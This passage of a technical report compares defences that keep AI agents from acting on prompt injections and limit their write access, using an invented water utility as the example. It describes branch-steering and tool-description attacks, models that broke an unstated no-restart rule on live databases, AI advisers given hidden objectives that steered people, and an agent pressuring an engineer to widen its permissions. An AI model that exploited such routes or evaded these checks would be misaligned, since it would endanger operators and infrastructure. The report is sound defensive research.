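Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only agents that call one another in a tree. It does not cover agents that communicate through message queues or shared stores, such as the shared folder at the invented utility.

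A fixed program can also contain branches, and false data can determine which branch runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and these agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that lacked this protection. Their plans had to allow for many possible situations, so they contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. An attacker couldn't add a step, but a fake button on a web page could make the agent run a branch meant for a real button.

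A program's branches can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a program that branches on an answer from the quarantined model. An injected instruction can make that answer depend on a private note, so an outsider who sees which branch ran learns something about the note. Tags that track data but not branches don't prevent this. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some such dependencies and that their extension has the same flaw.

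### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also hides untrusted text in variables, but its planner works one step at a time and can read the hidden text. FIDES labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. For example, if maintenance staff and contractors may read a repair record, and maintenance staff and operators may read an alarm log, only maintenance staff may read a summary of both.

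If the planner opens a variable that contains untrusted text, the planner's whole context becomes untrusted, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy. FIDES then blocks consequential actions, such as making a payment. The planner can avoid this by asking a quarantined model to answer in a fixed form. The labels can include the answer's type, ranked by how much information it can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy might allow an action that depends on an untrusted yes or no but reject one that depends on untrusted free text.

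Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is long out of date. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
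| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding text in variables recovered some of the lost work in three of the four settings. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. The version tested didn't enforce answer types, since few of the benchmark's tasks needed them. The case for passing typed values through FIDES therefore rests more on argument than on these results.

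FIDES prevents forbidden data from flowing directly into a tool call. It doesn't stop an observer from learning something from the agent's choice of tools, because preventing that would block too many useful actions.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft paper, argues that such comparisons overstate how much these checks hinder an agent. An agent without them would normally ask a person before each consequential action, whereas FIDES needs to ask only when an action breaks the policy. The paper introduces a version of FIDES called Prudentia, whose planner is given the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

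Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the person overlooks an instruction in the email, the agent may carry it out without asking again.

### The privilege that a defence leaves open

Most tests of these designs count how many attacks succeed. If a model ignores an injected instruction, the attack fails even if the defence would have allowed the harmful call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the defence directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, a program generates calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, then records which ones the defence allows.

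In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and change a standing rent payment to the new amount. The task requires a call that sets payment 7 to 1,200. A call to the same tool that redirects payment 6 to a stranger's account is unnecessary and harmful. A defence that only lists permitted tools cannot allow the first call without also allowing the second.

The program generated 10,471 tests. Sharma and colleagues weighted unnecessary calls by harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Claude Sonnet 5 made the defences' decisions in these results.

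| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | A fixed program and tags | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes a list of permitted calls and updates it | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
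| AC4A | A model writes the permissions once per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4%, 89.0% |

A simple list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, allowed 35.5%. All five defences allowed less, but each still allowed much that no task required. The first four differ too little on this measure to rank reliably, but they differ much more in how many tasks the agent could still finish. Progent and AC4A allowed almost the same amount, yet the agent's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent.

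CaMeL blocked the rent change the user had asked for, probably because the new amount came from a notice that an outsider could have written. Progent benefited from updating its list as the task went on. Without these updates, the weighted share of unneeded calls it allowed rose from 10.3% to 16.1%.

AgentDojo's grading confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest come from fixed rules in the researchers' program. The tests also present one call at a time, so a low score doesn't rule out harm from a series of permitted calls or from a program that acts on their results. A utility could use the method on its own agent by writing down the calls that a few common tasks need, changing the arguments and checking which altered calls are still permitted. It would also need the graph to know which permitted calls matter.

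### Tools added in mid-session

This analysis assumes that the list of tools stays the same, but an MCP client gets its list from each server at runtime, and a user may connect another server halfway through a task. Christodorescu and colleagues compare a new tool's description to code that a program loads while running. Web browsers routinely load code this way, but they track which site each script came from and restrict what it can access. Agents usually have no reliable version of either safeguard.

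Adding one arrow can create many new paths. Suppose 12 nodes lead to the hypothetical assistant, and someone connects it to a chat system that leads to 8 others. The assistant and those 12 nodes can now reach the chat system and those 8, which links up to 117 new pairs of nodes (13 × 9). The chat system's owner may not know about most of these pairs. The assistant's prompt may also already contain an injected instruction that was harmless until the chat system was connected.

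A graph drawn beforehand also misses a tool whose code changes while its name stays the same, a script that the agent writes and then runs, and a new program that starts reading an old folder. There is also a theoretical limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, whom Parisel cites, proved in the 1970s that no general procedure can always determine whether a user could ever acquire a particular permission if programs may freely create new objects and pass on permissions. The question is easy to answer when the set of nodes and arrows is fixed.

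This problem remains in CaMeL and FIDES because both treat tool descriptions as trusted, and the privileged model reads those descriptions when it writes its plan. A malicious description from a newly connected server would therefore reach the model that the design is supposed to protect.

It is safest to lock the list of tools, including their descriptions and versions, when a session starts. If an engineer needs another tool, the software can recompute the graph, show any new path to a pump or an outside address, and start a new session with an empty prompt. The engineer loses the earlier conversation, which is annoying in the middle of a repair, so a utility could allow exceptions for tools already reviewed in combination with the rest. To test the rule, a reviewer can connect a harmless new server during a session and ask the assistant to use it. If the call succeeds without a review,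 the graph on file no longer matches the system.

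## Designing the route by which changes are made

Locking the list of tools prevents new write routes from appearing during a session, but most useful agents have to change something. Suppose the invented utility's engineers want the assistant to correct maintenance intervals in the asset database and adjust the speed of pump 4. The developers could give it a writable SQL account and the *set pump speed* tool, but it would be safer to build one route for changes, in which the assistant can only request them and a separate program carries them out.

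### From request to result

The route has five steps:

1. *Request.* The agent fills in a form with fixed fields.
2. *Rehearsal.* A program makes the change on a copy of the system and measures the effects.
3. *Check.* A separate program compares the request and the measurements with fixed limits.
4. *Application.* A small program, the executor, makes the change. No other program on the route has write permission.
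5. *Read-back.* Another program looks up the result in a source that the executor doesn't control.

A request to speed up pump 4 might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 1042 | The executor never applies the same number twice |
| Equipment | Pump 4 | It must be on the list of adjustable pumps |
| Current speed | 60% | The executor refuses if the real speed is different |
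| New speed | 65% | The check compares it with the limits |
| Expiry | 14:30 | Nobody can use an old approval later |
| Reason | Free text | People can read it, but the programs ignore it |

The request gives the final speed because a command to "add 5 points" would add 10 if the software lost its connection and sent the command twice. The current speed matters because the assistant reads a replica that may be out of date. If an operator has slowed the pump to 40% since the replica was last updated, moving it to 65% would be a jump of 25 points instead of 5.

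A change to a maintenance interval is easy to rehearse on a copy of the asset database. To rehearse a change to a pump, the utility would need a simulation of its pipes and tanks, which is only as accurate as its data. Rehearsals can also have real effects. A copied work-order system may still contain the address of the real mail server, and could send a contractor to a pump that nobody has stopped. A reviewer should rehearse a work order for a test contractor and confirm that no message leaves the copy.

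An agent needs several copies of a database to compare several possible changes. *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, explains that agents need to create, switch between and delete many live copies with little overhead, and that current databases fall far short of this.

The check is useless if the assistant can edit a request after it has been approved. To prevent this, the checking program can compute a cryptographic hash of the request, a short code that changes if any field changes. The executor then accepts only requests whose hash the checking program has approved. A reviewer can test this by getting a request approved in a test system, changing one digit and submitting it to the executor, which should reject it.

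The executor should contain no language model and accept no free-form commands. For the database, it could run one parameterised update that changes only the interval column. For the pump, it could write to one register on one controller. The pump's executor has to be inside the plant, and a request can't reach it through a gateway that only sends data out. The utility would have to open a way in, for example by having the executor collect requests from the buffer network. That gives up part of the gateway's protection, so the engineers should first decide whether they need the assistant to adjust pump speeds.

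The last step is necessary because the executor's report that it set the pump speed to 65% shows only that it sent the command. A flow meter with its own connection can show whether the pump sped up. If the meter reading doesn't match the report, the executor should stop accepting requests until someone has investigated.

Reading back only the requested value would miss side effects. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* describes a benchmark of 100 simulated everyday tasks, in which 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements, about 10%, were safety failures. The read-back should therefore also compare nearby values, such as the other pumps' speeds, with what they were before the change.

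### Likeness to industrial controls

Like select-before-operate, this route separates preparing a command from carrying it out, but it also requires a program that the agent can't influence to decide whether the change is acceptable.

Like an independent safety system, the fixed limits apply however the agent behaves, but the check examines only requests. The invented utility therefore still needs its float switch, which measures the process itself and would act whether the cause was a bad request, a broken valve or heavy rain.

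A plant's engineers can also describe a dangerous condition with a few measurements, such as a water level or a pressure. Many software changes have no such measurement. For example, whether a database command is safe may depend on the size of a table and who is using it at that moment.

### PostgresAI's test on live databases

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026) reports a test of a similar route for database changes. The company sells tools for monitoring and copying PostgreSQL databases and aims to let one engineer oversee 1,000 database clusters, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

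Its benchmark, PGAIBench, gives models maintenance work on clusters that other programs are using. Each cluster has two nodes, a main server called the primary and a standby that can also answer queries. Valid SQL can still cause an outage on such a system. For example, a command that adds a rule to a table may need exclusive use of the table. If it has to wait for a slow report to finish, every new query on the table has to wait behind it.

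Models acting alone caused 13 measured harms. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, but in all five attempts at one task, it violated an implied rule against restarting the database. Three of those attempts broke live primaries. The other two stopped in rehearsal, but only because the change exceeded a threshold the model had set itself.

PostgresAI then proposed an arrangement with three roles:

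- *The analyst* is a model that investigates a problem and drafts a change. It can't write to the production database.
- *The auditor* is an independent model that reviews the request and the measurements from the rehearsal. It can approve the request, reject it or send it back.
- *The actor* is an ordinary program with the only write access. It rehearses each step on a two-node copy and applies only approved steps.

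When the company ran the models' earlier changes through this arrangement, the rehearsal and the auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes. They allowed 377 of the 378 other changes, which included some that the company had not classified as safe or harmful.

With only 13 harms, the true rate could be much lower than the observed 92.3% (12 of 13). The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 99.8%. Even that interval is valid only if the harms were independent, and they probably weren't, since one model broke the same rule repeatedly.

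The test was also retrospective, meaning that the models had already made the changes, so no analyst could respond to a rejection by revising its request, for better or worse. It was also in-sample, meaning that it used the same cases the designers had used to develop or adjust the method. Such results usually look better than results on new cases. The test is good evidence that the arrangement can catch real mistakes, but the 92.3% is not a reliable forecast.

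The approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is effective, since one that approved everything would have passed all 378 of the other changes and stopped no harm. With one known harm among 378 approved changes, 1,000 clusters that each made one such change a week would average two or three harmful changes a week in total. Ordinary changes may be safer than the benchmark's, but one engineer would still have a lot to watch.

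### What rehearsal missed

A copy can differ from the live system in the detail that makes a change dangerous. PostgresAI gives several examples:

| Change | Why it can look safe | What can happen in production |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an index, which speeds up searches | The primary's statistics show no use of it | Queries on a read replica slow down badly |
| Forbid empty values in a column | The command finishes quickly on a compact table | It locks a large table for much longer |
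| Delete a table | A copy with 128 rows disappears in milliseconds | Deleting a table of about 5.6 terabytes can hold up the standby |
| Add a function that creates temporary tables | It works with no idle connections | It causes contention with thousands of them |

The first mistake occurred in the benchmark when Grok 4.7 deleted indexes that the primary wasn't using. Each node counts only its own use of an index, so checks on the primary couldn't show that a replica relied on it. In the second case, the auditor, GLM-5.3, also failed, approving the dangerous lock after a fast result on the compact table. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite mistake as auditor, treating measurement noise as danger and blocking almost everything.

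These examples suggest putting as much of the check as possible into fixed rules. One rule could reject any command that deletes an index unless every node reports that the index is unused. Another could reject any command that locks a table above a certain size. A model can still look for problems that no rule covers, as long as its approval can't override a rule.

A reviewer should compare the copy's node count, table sizes and workload with production's, then submit a few changes known to be harmful. Submitting harmless ones too would show whether the auditor blocks everything. PostgresAI itself still requires the database owner to approve a change before it reaches production, according to a note that its founder, Samokhvalov, added to an old announcement in October 2026.

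### Write permission for one step

If the assistant needs to make many kinds of changes, building an executor for each may take too long. An alternative, which Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend, is to give the assistant a write tool for one step and then remove the tool.

AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into low-risk ones, which are usually read-only, and high-risk ones. The agent proposes its next calls, and if they are all low-risk, it gets every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If they are mixed, the high-risk calls have to wait. A second model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task's progress.

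AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 24.3% to 2.3% with GPT-4o, an outdated model. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 71.1% to 77.1%, possibly because the summaries helped the agent stop repeating the same call. Each task took about 1.8 times as long and cost twice as much. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, task completion fell slightly, from 67.4% to 66.0%.

AgenTRIM's results depend heavily on how tools are sorted. When the researchers labelled every tool low-risk, attacks succeeded much more often, and when they labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks. Most of the remaining successful attacks used an injected instruction to visit a website, which AgenTRIM allowed because it counts fetching a page as reading. The judging model is another possible weak point, because its summary draws on the results of earlier tool calls and hostile text in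 those results might influence it.

AgenTRIM decides which tool an agent may use, but a permitted tool can still receive the wrong values. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, address this with a system called PAuth. OAuth, the web's usual method for granting permissions, can let an agent make transfers but usually can't limit it to the transfer that the user wants. PAuth checks the exact values of each call:

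1. The user signs the text of a task, such as "if my credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my bank account".
2. The bank's own language model translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software extracts from it the one call the bank should expect, with its conditions.
3. The agent asks the card company for the balance and receives a signed answer of $1,200.
4. The agent asks the bank to pay $300 and passes on the signed balance. The bank verifies the signature, repeats the calculation and accepts.

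If an injected instruction changed the payment to $301 or sent it to a different recipient, the bank would ask the user before proceeding. The permission covers only what the task requires, so no permission is left over for a later task.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that the tasks didn't require. It stopped all 634 calls. When the wording of the tasks gave every necessary detail, it let all 100 through without asking the user for approval. With the original wording, 71 went through and 29 needed approval, for example because the agent had to find a value in a file. One of the 29 was to "check and update" a rent payment, without the new amount being given.

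At the invented utility, PAuth would work well for a request to "reduce pump 4's speed by a tenth". If the controller's signed reading was 60%, the executor would accept only 54%. A request to "set the speed that the contractor's report recommends" would go to the engineer. PAuth depends on each service translating the task correctly, and every service involved sees the task's full text. Services also have to install PAuth, or an organisation has to run a trusted proxy for them.

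*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding each risky tool from an agent until a trusted source has authorised its use. For instance, an agent answering an email can't see the sending tool until a separate step has confirmed the recipient.

Their program also chooses which sequence of tools to offer. It scores each sequence by adding the number of steps to λ times the total risk, where a medium-risk tool counts as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4, and picks the sequence with the lowest score. Suppose a task can be done in one step with a high-risk tool, or in three steps with no medium- or high-risk tools. The scores are 1 + 4λ and 3, so the program chooses the longer sequence only if λ is above 0.5.

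A low λ therefore causes more refusals, because the program picks the risky shortcut, finds no authorisation for it and stops. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed with λ at 0.5, and none failed at the default of 2. Under attack, none of the seven models tested made an injected high-risk call, whereas such calls occurred in 25% of trials when the program chose tools by usefulness alone.

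The tools in this benchmark were simulated. The protection also fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation, which could happen at the invented utility if the program looked for the word "approved" in a database field that the assistant can edit. The method doesn't check how the agent uses an authorised tool.

| Design | Unwanted actions | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTRIM | 2.3% of attacks succeeded, down from 24.3% | 77.1% of tasks completed, up from 71.1% |
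| PAuth | None of 634 calls passed | 29 of 100 tasks in their original wording needed the user's approval |
| Iyer and Babu's program | No injected high-risk calls | None refused at the default setting, but half of those needing authorisation at a weaker one |

The designs can't be ranked by these figures, because the studies used different attacks. PAuth's check on exact values seems best suited to a pump, because a safe command and a dangerous one may differ only in a number.

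All three designs still need credentials whose permissions an agent can't expand. In the experiments for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people specified the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service checked every call against them. One version also tied the credential to a private key, so a stolen copy wouldn't work without the key. Detailed rules for each task take effort to write. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that mistakes in them can create new security holes or block legitimate work.

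### Limits on a series of changes

A limit on the size of each change doesn't limit their total. Suppose the invented utility's check allows one change to pump 4's speed every 15 minutes, of at most 5 percentage points. If the pump starts at 60%, the assistant could request 65% at 12:00, 70% at 12:15, 75% at 12:30 and 80% at 12:45. Every request would pass, but the speed would rise by 20 points in 45 minutes.

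In a typical centrifugal pump, flow rises roughly in proportion to speed, and power rises roughly with the cube of speed. Raising the speed from 60% to 80% would increase the flow by about a third and multiply the power by (80/60)³, or about 2.4. The check therefore also needs a limit on total change, such as 10 percentage points in any 60 minutes.

The limit needs to apply to any 60 minutes because a count that restarted on the hour would let the assistant make changes at 12:30, 12:45, 13:00 and 13:15, a total of 20 points in 45 minutes. Even a rolling limit allows 40 points over four hours, so the pump also needs a fixed range, perhaps 50% to 70%, that only an engineer can change.

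The total should count movement in both directions. Otherwise, the assistant could raise and lower the speed by 5 points all day, wearing out the equipment without moving far from 60%. But the limit shouldn't stop an operator from returning the pump to a safe speed, so operators need a route for changes that don't count toward the total.

As with work orders, limits also have to cover several pumps together, because raising all twelve by 5 points at once could put too much pressure on a shared pipe. Engineers could limit the station's total flow or power. Tighter limits will sometimes delay a change that the plant needs quickly, and an operator will then have to make it.

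The check must handle requests one at a time and keep its running total somewhere the agent can't write. A reviewer can test the limit by submitting two requests at the same moment, then restarting the checking program and submitting another. The limit doesn't work if both simultaneous requests pass when only one should, or if the restart resets the total.

### Undoing changes and keeping backups

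Some harmful changes will get through, so the route should favour reversible changes. The executor can save the old value before each write, then read the new value back and restore the old one if the result looks wrong. Rehearsing the reversal along with the change would show whether the reversal works.

Restoring a setting doesn't always undo the effects of changing it. Returning pump 4 to 60% won't bring back water that has already drained from the tank, and nobody can unsend an email. For actions like these, a delay can help. The work-order system could hold each new order for ten minutes before notifying the contractor, although the wait would be a nuisance in an emergency.

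Recovering deleted data requires a backup, which neither the agent's account nor the executor's should be able to delete. At PocketOS, deleting one storage volume seemed at first to have removed the recent backups too. A standby database isn't a substitute, because it copies deletions from the main server within seconds. The utility could keep backups with a different provider and store that account's password where the assistant can't read it. A reviewer should try to delete a test backup with each credential on the route, then restore a backup to confirm that it works.

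A backup is most useful when people notice the damage quickly. Explain Analyze's *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, an unsigned blog post, argues that a deleted table is recoverable because the loss is obvious and easy to trace. Small errors that pass every check are harder to repair. The post doesn't measure how common such errors are, but its reasoning is sound. Suppose the hypothetical assistant lengthened a few maintenance intervals each week, and an engineer noticed after six months. Restoring a backup from before the changes would also erase six months of legitimate repair records, and the utility might not have kept one that old.

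If the old values were saved, the engineer could reverse only the assistant's changes. Someone could also check a random sample of its changes against the manufacturers' manuals each month, which might reveal the problem within weeks.

### Separate identities in the logs

To reverse the assistant's changes, the engineer has to know which changes it made. The assistant, the checking program and the executor therefore each need their own account. The executor makes every write, so the database's log would show only the executor's name unless the request number were recorded with each change. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends passing along the identities of both the agent and the user who made the original request, and authorising every call before it runs.

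Surapani and colleagues set a similar standard. A person should be able to trace each consequential action to whoever delegated it, check that it stayed within the authority delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

Investigators usually need more than one record. *SoK* (Lenard, Rasin and Wagner, 2026) describes how they reconstruct a database's past activity from audit logs, transaction logs and backups. An audit log records who did what, while a transaction log records the changes to the data. If the two disagree, someone may have altered one of them or made a change that the audit log doesn't cover.

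To check whether anything bypasses the route, a reviewer can list every speed change that pump 4's controller received in a month and match each one to an approved request or an operator's command. If a change matches neither, something else can write to the pump.

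## When people carry out what the agent cannot

A human proxy is a person who makes a change for an agent that lacks the permission or the means to make it. Suppose every speed change at the invented utility's pump 4 matches an approved request or an operator's command. The assistant may still have caused some of those commands, because an operator may have acted as its proxy by typing in a speed it recommended.

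| How a person becomes the proxy | At the invented utility | What might stop a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Following advice | An operator sets pump 4 to the speed the assistant suggests | The operator's knowledge of the pump |
| Approving a request | A supervisor clicks "approve" and the executor changes the speed | The supervisor's reading of the request |
| Doing ordered or paid work | A contractor closes a valve because a work order says to | A call to the control room first |
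| Yielding to pressure | An engineer widens the assistant's permissions after repeated complaints from it | A rule that a second person must agree |

An agent that cannot operate a valve can still get it moved by issuing a work order, if a technician carries it out. This takes longer than a direct command, and the technician may refuse. How much protection this gives depends on what the technician knows, how busy they are and whether they feel free to say no.

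### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved an AI system for cooling its data centres from giving advice to direct control, and published an account of each stage. Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from their computers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on readings that thousands of sensors had already collected. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Two more predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system wouldn't recommend settings that broke the operating limits.

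In tests at a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. They also cut the overhead in power usage effectiveness by 15%. Power usage effectiveness is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, and the overhead is the amount by which this ratio exceeds 1. A 15% cut would therefore lower a ratio of 1.20 to 1.17.

At this stage, operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they found that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

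The 2018 version acts directly, in a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The system, which runs in Google's cloud, takes a snapshot of the sensor readings.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. It picks the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.
4. The data centre's own control system checks those actions against a separate set of constraints and carries them out.

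A person who had to do the fourth step would face 288 sets of actions a day. Google replaced that work with eight safeguards.

| When they apply | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The system discards actions it has low confidence in, and two layers of software check the rest |
| During operation | Software monitors for broken constraints, and the cloud and the data centre stay in constant contact |
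| When something goes wrong | Control passes automatically to a neutral state, the transfer is gradual, and conventional rules can take over |
| At any time | Operators can override the system or switch it off |

Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. These figures can't show whether direct control saved more than advice, because the 40% came from an earlier test with a different measure. All of the figures come from Google itself.

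Neither account reports how often operators had rejected or altered a recommendation, so it's hard to tell how much protection was lost when they stopped vetting each one. Some of that protection moved into software, which isn't subject to fatigue. The local check resembles the executor's fixed limits in the route for permitted changes, since it applies no matter what the AI system proposes. Google's system also had an easier job than the hypothetical maintenance assistant because it took in sensor readings rather than contractors' reports, so nobody could redirect it by writing instructions in a report.

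A utility that starts with an advice-only assistant should expect its operators to make the same request that Google's operators made. It would be wise to settle the limits before they ask, while nobody is impatient for the change.

### The dispute over advice-only AI

People who worry about much more powerful AI systems have long argued over whether AI can stay advisory. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, and proposed "tool" AI as the alternative. In his description, both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent executes the action.

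Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can reject. He argued that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so they can leave out the second step. He also argued that a tool built this way might misinterpret a question but would have no reason to trick anyone, because it has no aims of its own.

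Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will be under constant pressure to become agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, perfecting everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. That limit is 2 times when the person takes half the time, but only about 1.1 times when they take 90% of it. Faster software increases the person's share of the time, so removing the person eventually becomes the only large improvement left.

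Gwern also expects agents to give better answers, not just quicker results, because an agent can choose which data to collect and try things out, while a tool has to learn from whatever data it gets. Google's cooling system did improve as its data grew, but the published graph doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of control.

Gwern also doubts that putting a person between the agent and the action provides much safety. A summary can omit a drawback or describe a plan in the most favorable terms, and people check less as they come to trust a tool. When many drivers follow the same navigation tool's directions, the tool changes the traffic although it controls no car, and Gwern calls such drivers "appendages" of the tool.

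The cooling case supports the economic argument well, since the operators themselves asked to be relieved of the work. The rising share of action tools among the MCP servers that people install also supports it. But Google gave its system a narrow operating range and a local check, which suggests that economic pressure to let agents act can lead to limited write access. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents that act.

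In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the advisory role more secure by design. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goals together. Scientist AI would be intelligent but would have very little ability to act and no goals.

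The system's training would reward only accurate probabilities, so in principle each question has one correct output and the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system has no influence. Otherwise, a forecast that a candidate will win might help the candidate win.

Bengio et al. (2025) acknowledge that a user could still turn their proposed non-agentic system, Scientist AI, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. They have software in mind, but an operator could complete the same loop by hand by asking for a pump setting, applying it, reporting the new flow and asking again. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm and to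 withhold the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

The paper is a research plan, and its safety argument doesn't apply to today's language models, which developers train to follow instructions and please users. Its idea of a guardrail is easier to reuse. But under all three positions, a reviewer still has to determine whether the people who receive an agent's advice judge it or merely carry it out.

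### How well people judge advice

People can follow bad advice and still be pleased with it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some decisions were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

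Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the September 2026 journal version of a study of three AI advisers. One was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and the third had the same objective plus a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that someone would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. Even so, 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision.

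The researchers had told these advisers to mislead, which an employer wouldn't do. But an injected instruction in a contractor's report could give the hypothetical assistant a similar hidden objective, and engineers' satisfaction scores would be unlikely to reveal it. A reviewer would learn more by asking the assistant about past faults whose causes the utility already knows, with and without a planted instruction in the records.

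Advice can also change what people do without improving their ability to assess it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed participants' planned and actual spending but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. The advice may have been sound, but people who followed it would have had little basis for noticing if it weren't.

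Utility operators know far more about pumps than most households know about inflation, but they could still lose the habit of working out settings themselves. One precaution is to have them write down their own choice before they see the assistant's. This takes extra time, so it suits rare and serious decisions better than routine ones. It also creates a record of how often operators abandon their own figure for the assistant's. If they nearly always do, they are not providing much of a check.

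### What approval figures show

Users accept nearly all the approval prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, even though such prompts look like a stronger safeguard than advice because nothing happens until a person agrees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

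A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. To find out what people miss, Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no projects of their own at stake and were probably less careful than an engineer at a real plant would be, but that can't easily explain the decline, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

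Anthropic used the study to argue for auto mode, in which a model judges each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The difference is large, but Anthropic sells the product, and the testers did so poorly that they were easy to beat. Sharma, Lin and colleagues tested five defences for unneeded calls, and auto mode did worst. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

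Users respond differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of these plans. Some presumably wanted a different feature and hadn't spotted any danger. Still, people have opinions about plans, and they are asked to approve them much less often than single commands.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

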